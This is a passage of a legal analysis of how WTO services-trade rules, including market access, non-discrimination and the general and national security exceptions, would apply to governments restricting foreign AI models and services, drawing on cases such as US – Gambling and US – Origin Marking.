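The treaty is more helpful to a specialist the Japanese consultancy transfers from Tokyo, or to a self-employed adviser from Kenya on a two-month contract. Both can fall within mode 4, but they need a commitment that covers them. The United States' *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) includes staff transferred within a company. Panizzon and Bisong cite an estimate that 80 per cent of mode 4 commitments concern skilled work, so AI specialists are more likely to be covered than most migrant workers.

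Even then, the annex only requires that people covered by a commitment be allowed to supply their service on the commitment's terms. The United States could argue that the specialist from Tokyo may still advise clients without one of the available tools. Japan would do better to present the loss as harm to the consultancy, with the number of affected staff as evidence.

### Exempting some foreign firms and not others

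If the United States denied a model to all foreign-owned consultancies, Japan would have to rely on national treatment. If the United States then exempted consultancies from one foreign country, Japan might also have an MFN claim, which does not depend on the US schedule of commitments.

The exemptions for Mythos 5 on 26 June show how this could happen. The Commerce Department's letter listed the exempt organisations in an annex, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). If every listed organisation were American-owned, a Japanese-owned bank in New York could complain only that American banks had an advantage. If the list included a British-owned bank in the same city, Japan could also object that the British-owned bank was treated better than the Japanese-owned one.

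A list of company names does not explicitly distinguish by nationality, so Japan could not presume likeness between the approved and refused companies. The United States might say that it chose organisations that defend critical infrastructure. That would explain why it approved a British-owned power company and refused a Japanese-owned advertising agency, which do not compete with each other anyway. It would be a poor explanation for approving only one of two similar banks, unless their security differed. Japan would have a stronger case if the United States had approved several British-owned banks and refused every comparable Japanese-owned one.

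The exemption for the listed organisations' foreign employees could add to the advantage. A Brazilian analyst could use Mythos 5 at a listed bank but not at an unlisted one, which might make it easier for the listed bank to hire skilled foreigners. Brazil would have no MFN claim on the analyst's behalf, because the analyst's nationality is the same in both jobs. But Japan could cite this as further evidence that the United States had worsened the conditions of competition for the Japanese bank.

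## May a government keep foreign AI services out of its market?

A government takes its greatest legal risk when it shuts out foreign AI services. The company it excludes is a foreign supplier and the sale is an import, so all the main GATS duties can apply. If the government has opened the sector that covers hosted models, a ban on foreign models will usually breach its commitments, and the government will need an exception to justify it. The leading case is about online betting.

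### Antigua's complaint

Jay Cohen, an American, ran an internet sports-betting business based in Antigua. After the United States jailed him under a 1961 law against taking bets by wire, Antigua and Barbuda brought a WTO complaint, as Pauwelyn recounts in *Rien ne Va Plus?* (2005). The WTO's Appellate Body decided the case, *US – Gambling*, in 2005. It considered three federal laws that together banned remote betting, and dropped the claims against eight state laws because Antigua had not properly made its case against them.

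The United States denied that it had opened its betting market. Its schedule did not mention gambling, but it listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" with "none" under limitations on market access through mode 1, meaning that it set no limits. The United States argued that "sporting" included gambling, so the exception covered it.

The Appellate Body disagreed. The entry closely followed W/120, and the UN classification behind that list puts gambling under other recreational services and gives sporting services a separate code. Drafts of the American schedule had included a note that its sectors matched W/120. The United States dropped the note from the final version, but other governments could not have guessed that this changed the meaning of an entry whose wording stayed the same. A government that copied "data processing" from the same list would have similar trouble arguing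 that it meant something narrower.

The next issue was whether a ban is a quota. Article XVI refers to limits "in the form of numerical quotas", and the United States pointed out that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body replied that the article is about quantities and that zero is a quantity, so the United States had imposed a "zero quota" by banning remote betting, a service it had promised to admit.

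The panel had warned that under the American reading, a law banning all foreign services would escape Article XVI because it contained no number. The Appellate Body also cited the WTO's 1993 scheduling guidelines, which give nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit equivalent to a zero quota. A rule that only domestic companies may offer hosted AI would fit that example almost exactly.

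The panel also found that a full mode 1 commitment covers every means of delivery and every service in the sector. The United States did not appeal this finding. A government with such a commitment therefore could not justify blocking foreign AI websites by arguing that the companies could still supply their services by other means, such as post.

A ban on one company is less clearly a quota. If a government blocks only DeepSeek, any number of other companies may still serve its residents. A ban on all Chinese AI companies is closer to the example in the guidelines, although it leaves other foreign companies free to sell. China could argue that Article XVI promises market access for each member's suppliers, so a quota of zero for Chinese companies breaches it. That argument is probably right, and China would also have an MFN claim.

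The Appellate Body also left open whether Article XVI covers bans aimed at customers. The panel had found that it did not cover four state laws that punished gamblers instead of betting companies. Antigua appealed, but the Appellate Body did not decide the point because it had already dropped the claims against those laws. A government might therefore avoid the market access rule by prohibiting its residents from using a foreign model, without prohibiting the company from supplying it. National treatment would still be a problem, because Article XVII has no closed list of restrictions.

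### Is a ban really a quota?

Many trade lawyers disliked the zero-quota ruling. Pauwelyn argues that the betting ban was domestic regulation because the United States had prescribed how anyone, American or foreign, could offer gambling, much as it might set a technical standard. The GATS treats such rules far more leniently than quotas. A government that has opened a sector may generally regulate it as long as it does not discriminate against foreigners.

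Article VI adds some limits on licensing, qualification and technical requirements. Until members agree on more detailed rules, a requirement breaches that part of the article only if it undermines a commitment, creates an unnecessary barrier, and was not reasonably foreseeable when the government made the commitment. If every ban counts as a zero quota under Article XVI, a complaining government doesn't have to prove any of this. Pauwelyn also points out that WTO members were still negotiating rules on domestic regulation, and that those negotiations would have had little purpose if Article XVI already prohibited much of that regulation.

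Irwin and Weiler (2008) accept the Appellate Body's reading of Article XVI but criticise its reasoning. They think the Appellate Body was preoccupied with the text and reluctant to discuss policy. They note that a panel would have treated a similar measure on goods as internal regulation and required proof of discrimination. In their view, the facts would have allowed a decision under national treatment instead.

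Pauwelyn's concern is serious for AI safety rules that apply to everyone. Suppose a country has committed to open its data processing sector and then bans all hosted models that explain how to make nerve agents. Since the commitment covers every service in the sector, another government could call the ban a zero quota on one kind of AI service. The country would then need an exception to defend an ordinary safety law, which its negotiators can hardly have expected. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quotas and regulation.

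On the other hand, it would be strange if a government could not limit entry to five foreign companies but could exclude them all. Pauwelyn answers that the rules against discrimination would still prohibit a protectionist ban. That seems good enough for most cases, although a panel would probably still follow the Appellate Body's reading.

The objection does little to defend a nationality-based limit. It relies on the betting ban applying equally to American and foreign suppliers, whereas a ban on Chinese AI singles out suppliers by origin. A panel could accept all of Pauwelyn's argument and still find a breach of MFN, and of national treatment if the government had made a commitment.

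### The general exceptions

A government that has breached the GATS may still have a defence under Article XIV if its measure is necessary for one of several purposes. The most relevant ones for AI are:

- protecting public morals or maintaining public order, which a footnote limits to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society
- protecting human, animal or plant life or health
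- securing compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the GATS, including laws on fraud, safety and the privacy of personal data

A government could invoke the health exception against a model that helps people make pathogens, and it might invoke the public order exception against one that helps them attack power grids. If a chatbot company mishandles its users' conversations, the government would probably rely on its privacy law.

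Necessity is an objective test, so a panel does not have to accept the government's own view that its measure is necessary. Under the approach the WTO Appellate Body set out in *US – Gambling*, a panel considers how important the interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it, and how much the measure restricts trade. The panel then compares the measure with any alternative the complaining government proposes. The defending government can reject an alternative that would be prohibitively expensive, technically unworkable or unable to provide the level of protection it has chosen. It does not have to identify and rule out every possible alternative.

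The United States passed this test on appeal. It said that remote betting encouraged money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and underage gambling, and the panel accepted that the speed, reach and anonymity of online betting created special risks. But the panel ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because nobody can compare a law with talks whose outcome is unknown. Antigua had proposed no other acceptable alternative, so the American laws were "necessary" to protect public morals or public order. By the same reasoning, a government would not have to seek a safety agreement with China before blocking a Chinese model.

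The defence then failed on the opening words of Article XIV, known as the chapeau. Under the chapeau, a government may not apply its measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries with like conditions, or to a disguised restriction on trade. The United States said it banned remote betting by everyone. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appears to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online if the states involved allow it. The United States replied that the Act was a civil statute and could not implicitly repeal criminal laws.

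The Appellate Body did not decide whether the Act really exempted American companies. It held that the United States had failed to prove that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign betting on horses, and the defence failed for that reason alone. (A WTO arbitrator later allowed Antigua to retaliate.)

Antigua had also named four American companies that it claimed offered remote betting without being prosecuted. The panel found this relevant, but the Appellate Body wanted evidence about the overall pattern of enforcement, since prosecutors may leave a company alone for many reasons. The Appellate Body also noted that the United States could have argued that any discrimination was justified, but had not. A government with a good reason for treating foreign AI differently could try that argument.

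### Blocks on DeepSeek and on American chatbots

Some limits on foreign AI services look fairly easy to defend. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after judging the company's answers about its practices inadequate. The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025, also over privacy, and allowed them to resume in April.

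Both governments could rely on the exception for privacy laws. Italy could also answer a charge of discrimination by noting that the same authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, an American service, in 2023. The Korean measure was milder because people who already had the app could keep using it while DeepSeek made changes. If another country imposed a permanent ban over similar concerns, China could propose such a suspension as a less restrictive alternative.

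China's own limits are broader. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to undergo a security assessment and register with regulators. Regulators can also have non-compliant services from abroad blocked. An article in Lawfare says that registration excludes every company that does not pass, and that the requirements extend to the inputs used to produce a model. A foreign developer might therefore struggle to bring a model it had already trained into compliance, even if the rules also apply to Chinese developers.

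The United States could rely on China's commitment on data processing. China would probably reply that chatbots are telecommunications services, that its rules apply to everyone, and that it needs those rules to protect public morals. China made a public morals argument in *China – Publications*, where it had allowed only certain state-owned companies to import publications because they screened the content. The defence failed because the government could have done the screening itself. The United States could similarly propose that Chinese regulators review foreign models on the same terms as domestic ones.

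A complaint would still be awkward for the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so China could reasonably ask whether any American company wanted to enter its market. This would not necessarily defeat the claim, because WTO law protects the opportunity to compete and does not require proof of lost sales.

### Government purchasing and public use

The United States has debated much wider limits on Chinese AI. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to bar Chinese models from government agencies and contractors, according to Semafor. In August CEPA, a Washington think tank, discussed a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had imposed no such ban and had relied on narrower tools such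 as procurement restrictions.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The chairs compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

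The GATS treats these two bars differently. Article XIII exempts government procurement rules from the MFN, market access and national treatment obligations if agencies buy the services for governmental purposes and do not resell them commercially or use them to supply commercial services. An agency may therefore refuse, for any reason, to buy Chinese AI. A separate WTO agreement opens some government purchasing, but only between the members that have joined it, and China has been negotiating to join for years.

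| Measure | Does the procurement exemption cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A federal agency may not buy Chinese AI | Yes |
| A contractor may not use Chinese AI in work for the government | Probably |
| A contractor may not use Chinese AI for any customer | Doubtful |
| A private power company may not use Chinese AI in its control room | No |
| Nobody in the country may use Chinese AI | No |

Contractors are the difficult case. The annual defence law for fiscal year 2026 targets DeepSeek by name, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, forbids defence contractors to use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract". This restriction is much like a government telling a builder which materials to use in a government office. If it also covered the contractor's work for private customers, it would be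 hard to describe as a condition of the government's purchase.

Article XIII may also not cover free services. It refers to services that agencies purchase, but the October bar on DeepSeek applies to using its products as well as buying them. China could argue that an official who opens a free chatbot has purchased nothing. The wording supports this argument, but it would be a strange one to bring to the WTO, because it would give the government less control over free software on its own computers than over software it pays for.

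The administration has considered a milder option for private companies, which is to make them publicly disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This would not be a quota, because anyone could still use the models. But a disclosure duty that applies only to Chinese AI could breach MFN or national treatment if it drives customers to other suppliers, and the reported aim is to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models.

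Much of this debate is about models that companies download. In October, the three models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. If an American company runs a Chinese model on servers in Ohio and sells access to it, the hosted service is American, so China would have to show that the ban harmed a Chinese service or supplier, perhaps through the developer's licensing business. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Those agreements would help China show that there is trade to protect.

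If model weights are goods, China would have a better claim, because the GATT's general ban on export restrictions also covers import restrictions. A ban on DeepSeek's own hosted service is a simpler case, because a company in China is supplying customers in the United States through mode 1.

### A ban by origin or a safety test

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for all models and market access for those that pass. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also argues against a ban but warns that the United States should not ignore the risks of Chinese models.

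A test for everyone is much easier to defend under the GATS:

| Legal question | Ban on Chinese AI | Safety test for all models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFN | Discriminates openly | No breach on its face |
| National treatment | Discriminates openly | A breach only if the test puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage in practice |
| Market access | Probably a zero quota | Probably not a quota, if any supplier can qualify |
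| Necessity | The government must explain why testing would not be enough | Easier to show, if a defence is needed |
| Chapeau | The government must justify singling out China | The government must apply the test evenly |

The United States might argue that testing cannot protect it well enough. Cotton's letter warns that developers could hide backdoors in open-weight models and that audits give only limited assurance. The House report finds that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. If so, China could not rely on testing as an alternative, because testing would not achieve the level of protection the United States had chosen.

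The United States would still have to explain why American models, which could also contain hidden flaws, do not need a ban. It could answer that Chinese developers are subject to pressure from Beijing. This is a plausible reason for extra caution in a power grid's control system, but it is much less convincing for a restaurant that uses a downloaded model to write menus and has no sensitive data.

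Cyberattacks would be a weaker justification. The House committees cite reports that someone who breached several large South Korean financial institutions used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A criminal can download open weights anywhere and is unlikely to obey a ban, and Remler adds that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A panel would therefore doubt that stopping a law-abiding company in Ohio from using the model contributes much to preventing attacks.

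A government could also repeat the American mistake over horse racing by exempting its own companies from a ban. The House report notes that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products. If the United States banned Chinese models as unsafe but allowed American companies to sell products built on the same weights, it would have to show that the companies' changes removed the danger. Otherwise, the exemption would look much like the one for American betting companies.

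A test that applies to domestic and foreign firms alike can also favour the domestic ones. Chander warns that a government could limit a rule to companies above a certain size and set the threshold so that all its local companies fall below it. An expensive test that only domestic laboratories can carry out might have a similar effect.

A government may still consider that a model comes from abroad. Chander gives the example of Volvo, whose system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognise kangaroos because of the way they jump. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained on Norwegian patients may make more mistakes in Kenya. If Kenya tested every diagnostic model on Kenyan patients, foreign models might fail more often, but Kenya could cite their errors rather than their origin.

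### China's complaints about app bans

China has objected at the WTO to bans on its apps but has never obtained a ruling. In June 2020 India banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok. In September the US Commerce Department issued orders against TikTok and WeChat. According to the law firm BCLP, the orders barred American app stores from distributing or updating either app, prohibited payments through WeChat in the United States, and restricted services such as internet hosting.

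In October, China raised both countries' actions at a closed meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, as Bermingham reported in *TikTok, WeChat bans by US and India broke WTO rules, China says*. China called the American measures "clearly inconsistent with WTO rules", according to Mobile World Live, and complained that the United States had cited national security without giving evidence. It made the same criticism of India.

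A statement in the council has no legal effect by itself. Farge (2020) noted that China would have to bring a formal complaint, and it appears never to have done so over either country's bans. It soon had less reason to challenge the American bans, because federal judges blocked the main restrictions before they took effect and President Biden revoked the underlying orders in June 2021.

India's ban remained in force, so China could have pursued that complaint. India would probably have invoked the security exception, which has its own tests. Trade experts also told Bermingham that a Chinese case would probably provoke a countersuit over the many foreign apps and websites that China blocks.

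## When does the national security exception apply?

The security exception lets a government break its GATS obligations to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. WTO panels interpreted near-identical clauses in other agreements in 2019, 2020 and 2022. They left governments wide freedom to decide what their security requires, but decided for themselves whether there was an emergency in international relations. The United States rejects this approach. If a panel applied it to AI, a government could probably defend cutting off an enemy or a foreign army, but it would struggle to defend a limit based only on worry about a powerful technology.

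### What the clause permits

The exception, Article XIV bis, closely follows Article XXI of the GATT, which dates from 1947. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, print both texts, which compare as follows:

| Subject | GATS Article XIV bis | GATT Article XXI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A government may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | The same |
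| Military supply | Services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment" | Traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment |
| Nuclear materials | Fissionable and fusionable materials | Fissionable materials only |
| Emergencies | Action taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations | The same |
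| United Nations | Action to meet obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security | The same |
| Notice | Members must inform the Council for Trade in Services | No such clause |

Both articles let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in relation to military supply, nuclear materials and emergencies. Unlike the necessity test in the general exceptions, this wording lets the government judge what is necessary. The clause is therefore at least partly self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it decides whether some of its conditions are met. The main dispute about the exception is how many of the conditions the government can decide for itself.

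The GATT's military supply clause covers trade in weapons regardless of who buys them, but the GATS clause has no list of warlike services and depends only on what a service is for. A government could therefore use the GATS clause to stop a company from hosting a model for a foreign navy, but not to stop it from hosting the same model for a hospital, even if the model is very good at planning attacks.

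Article XIV bis doesn't specify whose military it covers. The Havana Charter of 1948, a treaty for a trade organisation that never came into being, had a similar clause on goods that expressly included the military "of any other country". That supports applying the GATS clause to foreign militaries as well as a government's own, which is also the more sensible reading.

Article XIV bis has no equivalent of the chapeau under which the American defence failed in *US – Gambling*, so it doesn't separately prohibit arbitrary discrimination between countries. Some negotiators wanted to merge the security and general exceptions, which would have applied that prohibition to both, but they failed. A government that meets the conditions of Article XIV bis may therefore single out one country.

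Members must inform the Council for Trade in Services, as fully as possible, of measures they take under the military, nuclear, emergency and UN provisions, and of when those measures end. The wording does not make notice a condition for using the exception, so a government that forgot to notify would probably keep its defence.

### Russia's transit restrictions

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel report to interpret a WTO security exception. From January 2016, Russia required Ukrainian goods travelling to Kazakhstan by road or rail to enter its territory from Belarus, under seal and with registration cards. Later that year it banned some of this transit. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that the panel could not review the restrictions because Russia had invoked the security exception. It did not try to show that they complied with ordinary trade rules.

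The panel saw three ways to read "which it considers". The phrase might let a government decide only whether its measure is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the listed circumstances exists. The panel rejected the last and widest reading because the list is meant to limit the government's discretion, and it could not do that if a government could simply declare an emergency.

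A later panel condensed the resulting test into four steps:

1. There is a war or other emergency in international relations.
2. The government took the measure during it.
3. The government has explained its essential security interests well enough for a panel to assess the link with the measure.
4. The measure is not so remote from the emergency that it is implausible that the government considers it necessary.

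On the first step, the panel in Russia's case said that an emergency generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military or public order interests. The panel found that the situation between Russia and Ukraine was an emergency because the UN General Assembly had recognised it as involving armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible, so Russia could rely on the emergency even though many governments blamed Russia for it.

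A government must define its essential security interests in good faith and may not simply relabel a trade interest. The closer the emergency is to war, the less the government has to explain. Russia had said very little, and at one point described the situation as a hypothetical about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict made Russia's interest in its border obvious. It ruled in Russia's favour because the restrictions were also plausibly connected to that interest, and it left Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

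### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

Saudi Arabia won only part of the next case. In June 2017 it had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing programmes that belonged to beIN, a Qatari sports channel. Qatar complained under the WTO agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception with the same wording on emergencies.

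In *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel found that there was an emergency, relying on the break in relations and the seriousness of the accusations. It then considered two Saudi measures separately. Saudi Arabia had in effect prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, which plausibly formed part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It had also failed to prosecute beoutQ, but the panel found no connection between that failure and the policy, because Saudi officials could have prosecuted a pirate without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, including European football leagues.

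Under the panel's approach, showing that an emergency exists does not justify everything a government does during it. If a broad AI order cuts off both a foreign intelligence service and a chain of dental clinics, a panel may accept the first restriction and reject the second.

### The American defeats of December 2022

The United States lost its two cases because the panels found no emergency in international relations. In 2018 it had imposed additional tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, while exempting some countries. According to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the United States argued that an oversupply of steel was such an emergency.

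The panel in *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022) did not accept that excess capacity was an emergency that triggered the exception. The United States had cited statements in which the G7 and others expressed serious concern about excess capacity, but these also called for cooperation to address it. 小林's Japanese commentary on the case, *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity.

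The other dispute was over a United States requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the mark "China", introduced after China imposed a national security law there in 2020. In *US – Origin Marking* (2022), the panel compared the English text of the exception with the equally authoritative French and Spanish versions, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", in effect a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

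The panel placed relations between countries on a scale from friendly to completely broken down. Most political tensions, even serious ones, are not close enough to a breakdown to count as an emergency. Many governments had condemned events in Hong Kong, and some had suspended extradition treaties. But trade between the United States and Hong Kong continued largely as before, as did agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. The panel therefore found no emergency.

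This panel gave governments more room than the one in Russia's case in two respects. It did not require an emergency to involve defence or military interests, although it expected that most would. It also said that an emergency need not arise in the invoking government's own relations, since a war between other countries could affect that government too.

None of these rulings was about services, and no panel appears to have interpreted Article XIV bis. A panel would probably use the same test for emergencies, because the wording is the same and the panel in the Saudi case applied the test from the Russian case to a different agreement. It is harder to predict how a panel would read the military supply clause, because all four rulings concerned emergencies.

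WTO members adopted only the report in Russia's case. Saudi Arabia and the United States appealed the others after the Appellate Body had stopped functioning, so those reports never took effect. A later panel could still follow their reasoning.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

The US government says that it alone decides when the exception applies. It repeated this when Taiwan asked to join the consultations in the dispute over US chip controls. The US ambassador to the WTO agreed to the request but wrote in a letter that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement" (Pagán, 2023). A footnote to the letter cites Article XIV bis, so the US position extends to services.

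The United States accepts that a panel may hear such a case, but thinks that all it can do is record that a government has invoked the exception. It offers several arguments for this view:

- **Text.** "Which it considers" applies to the entire clause, including the circumstances.
- **Subject matter.** In its *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) in the Hong Kong dispute, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) called essential security an "inherently political and subjective judgment" for each member.
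- **Practice.** The United States says that it has held this view since the 1940s, and that other governments took the same position when someone challenged their security measures.

The textual argument is the most important, and the panel in Russia's case acknowledged that the words and grammar alone could support it. But the United States' own reading of the grammar creates some difficulty for the argument. In the steel litigation, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* explained that the phrase "taken in time of" modifies "action", not "essential security interests". The *Origin Marking* panel read the sentence in much the same way but drew the opposite conclusion. If an action must be taken in time of war and the government must also consider it necessary, the government's opinion settles only the second condition.

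The drafting history also favours review. In 1947 a Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant and worried about a loophole. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, answered that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun", so the drafters had tried to cover real security needs without letting countries protect their industries "under every conceivable circumstance". That aim is hard to reconcile with a right to invoke the exception without review.

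State practice is less helpful to either side. The *Origin Marking* panel called governments' past statements a "mixed bag". However, the United States made a fair complaint about the first ruling in 2019, when it told WTO members that the panel had argued Russia's case, since Russia had barely presented a defence. Someone who distrusts panels on security could reasonably ask how closely they will examine a government that presents a fuller defence.

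The EU thinks the government decides only whether its measure is necessary, and that a panel may still ask whether the government could plausibly believe that it is. China, a third party in Russia's case, was more cautious about review. It accepted that panels could review the use of the exception, but urged "extreme caution" and said governments had sole discretion over their own security interests. Both positions leave room for a panel to decide whether an emergency exists.

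Governments that support panel review of security claims in principle do not always agree with panels about the facts. In the Hong Kong case, the EU said there were significant signs of an emergency, but the panel found no emergency. Such a government may therefore be more sympathetic to another government's security claim than the panel is.

The text and the history both favor partial review, which also preserves the point of having a list. But the American position has practical consequences, because the United States refused to remove the Hong Kong marking after it lost the dispute. According to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022), a USTR spokesman said the United States would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO".

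### How the test applies to limits on AI

Assume that each of these measures breaches at least one GATS duty, and that a panel follows the earlier rulings:

| Measure | Is there an emergency? | Is there a military supply link? | Does the measure plausibly protect security? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The June 2026 order, which covered allies | Not with the allies, but perhaps elsewhere | Only for a small share of users | Doubtful for many users |
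| A European limit on Russian users | Probably | For military users, though the government may not need it | Yes |
| An American limit on Chinese users | Uncertain | For military users and their suppliers | Probably |
| A limit on foreigners' use of models with proven cyber capability | Not because of the capability alone | Depends on the customer | Yes |

#### The June 2026 order

If the order breached a main GATS duty, it most likely did so by cutting off foreign companies' branches in the United States, such as a Japanese consultancy's New York office. If Japan had complained, the United States would have needed a defence.

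The United States had no emergency in its relations with Japan, but it could argue that the relevant emergency was elsewhere. In support, it could cite the American delegate's 1947 example of the years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it controlled its trade because of the fighting in Europe. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) raises the question of what would have happened if the United States had justified its steel tariffs by citing China, the Middle East or the war in Ukraine.

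The same question arises for AI. The June letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, so the United States might cite Russia's war against Ukraine as the emergency and say it feared that Russian intelligence would use Anthropic's models through accounts in friendly countries.

That would be a better defence than relying on the models' capabilities alone, but officials acted because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, not because of a development in relations with Russia. The order also did not cover American accounts, which a Russian agent could also use. The United States could answer that an imperfect precaution can still be plausible, and the test sets a low bar. If it said the emergency was continuing, it would also have to explain why it lifted the order after eighteen days, perhaps by saying that the risk from the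 models had fallen.

A panel would probably be most sceptical of restrictions on customers whom the government could easily identify as harmless. It might accept a short interruption of service for everyone while officials investigated, but not a lasting ban on the Japanese consultancy.

The military supply clause would not help a government much in defending a nationality-based limit on AI access. In Russia's case, the panel said that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim. An order that cuts off a few possible military users along with huge numbers of students, nurses and office workers does not have that relationship with military supply.

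#### A limit on one rival state

A limit on a rival is easier to defend if relations have already broken down. If Poland stopped its AI companies from serving a Russian-owned firm during the war in Ukraine, it could point to the war, the sanctions and the earlier ruling that the situation from 2014 was an emergency. It could also easily explain why it did not want to give a Russian firm a capable model.

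American relations with China are much harder to classify. The two countries restrict each other's technology, and each accuses the other of threatening its security. But they also have embassies and trade on an enormous scale, which does not look like the near-breakdown that *Origin Marking* requires. The United States has a better chance under the test in Russia's case, which includes "heightened tension or crisis". Jaffe considers it a surprisingly close call whether a security defence of American chip controls is viable, and an American limit on Chinese access to AI would raise many of the same issues.

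The United States could cite its own restrictions as evidence that relations had collapsed. In the Saudi case, Japan called a similar argument circular, because a government would be using its decision to cut ties as proof of the emergency that justified it. The panel nevertheless gave considerable weight to the break in relations, as well as to similar action by other countries and the accusations of terrorism. A few American export controls would be much weaker evidence than a complete break with China.

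The military supply clause may be more useful against China. The United States could clearly stop an AI company from serving the Chinese army or a contractor that designs its missiles. The word "indirectly" might also cover a civilian cloud company that resells the AI service to the army. But the link to the military weakens as the restriction covers more customers. To justify excluding a Chinese-owned restaurant chain, the United States would have to argue that almost any Chinese customer might pass the service to the military.

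Some history supports the United States' position. In 1949, GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing, and Jaffe reads the early cases as support for a powerful security exception. But the *Origin Marking* panel treated the 1949 decision as specific to its facts and found that it did not settle what the exception means.

Commercial motives could weaken the defence. In its chip complaint, China quotes the policy statement in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which refers to American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The June letter to Anthropic relied on the same Act. A government may have both commercial and security reasons for a measure, but if its officials mostly talk about staying ahead of competitors, a panel will more easily suspect them of relabelling a trade interest as a security interest.

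#### A limit on models with proven cyber capability

Suppose tests show that a model can break into power companies' networks, and a government reserves the model for domestic companies. To use the exception, the government has to show that one of the listed circumstances exists. The measure has a plausible security purpose, with much better evidence behind it than a vague fear of AI, but a plausible purpose is only the last step of the legal test.

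A cyberattack could help a government show that there is an emergency in international relations. If a foreign state had used AI to shut down hospitals and relations had then collapsed, the government would have a good case. A wave of attacks by criminal gangs would be less convincing. It could be an emergency for the police and the hospitals without being one in international relations, unless it seriously disrupted relations between states.

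The government might instead argue that the model is a weapon. This defence could be stronger for restricting downloads of the model's weights than for restricting a hosted service, even if both let the user carry out the same attack. If weights count as goods, the government could argue that weights built for cyberattacks are "implements of war" under the GATT, whoever buys them. The GATS has no equivalent wording, so a hosted service would have to serve a military customer, at least indirectly, to qualify.

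The argument about weapons has limits even for goods. Many cyber models can find flaws for engineers to repair or intruders to exploit. A panel might hesitate to call such a general tool an implement of war, just as it might with a lorry that can carry soldiers or furniture.

### Is worry about AI enough?

A government might believe that advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Preventing either would surely be an essential security interest. But the treaty allows a measure protecting such an interest only if the measure also concerns military supply or nuclear materials, or is taken during a war or other emergency.

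The drafters could exempt a dangerous technology without requiring an emergency, as they did in the nuclear clause. They listed fissionable materials in the GATT in 1947, two years after the first atomic bombs. Negotiators added fusionable materials when they wrote the GATS, but they have not added AI. If "emergency in international relations" already covered any technology capable of causing a catastrophe, the nuclear clause would be much less necessary.

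The best reply is that this makes governments wait until relations have collapsed, which is too long for a government that wants to prevent an AI-assisted attack. "Emergency" is also a general term, and the Appellate Body accepted in *China – Publications* that what such terms apply to can change over time. The drafters could not have listed hosted AI in 1947, so its absence from the text is poor evidence that they meant to exclude it.

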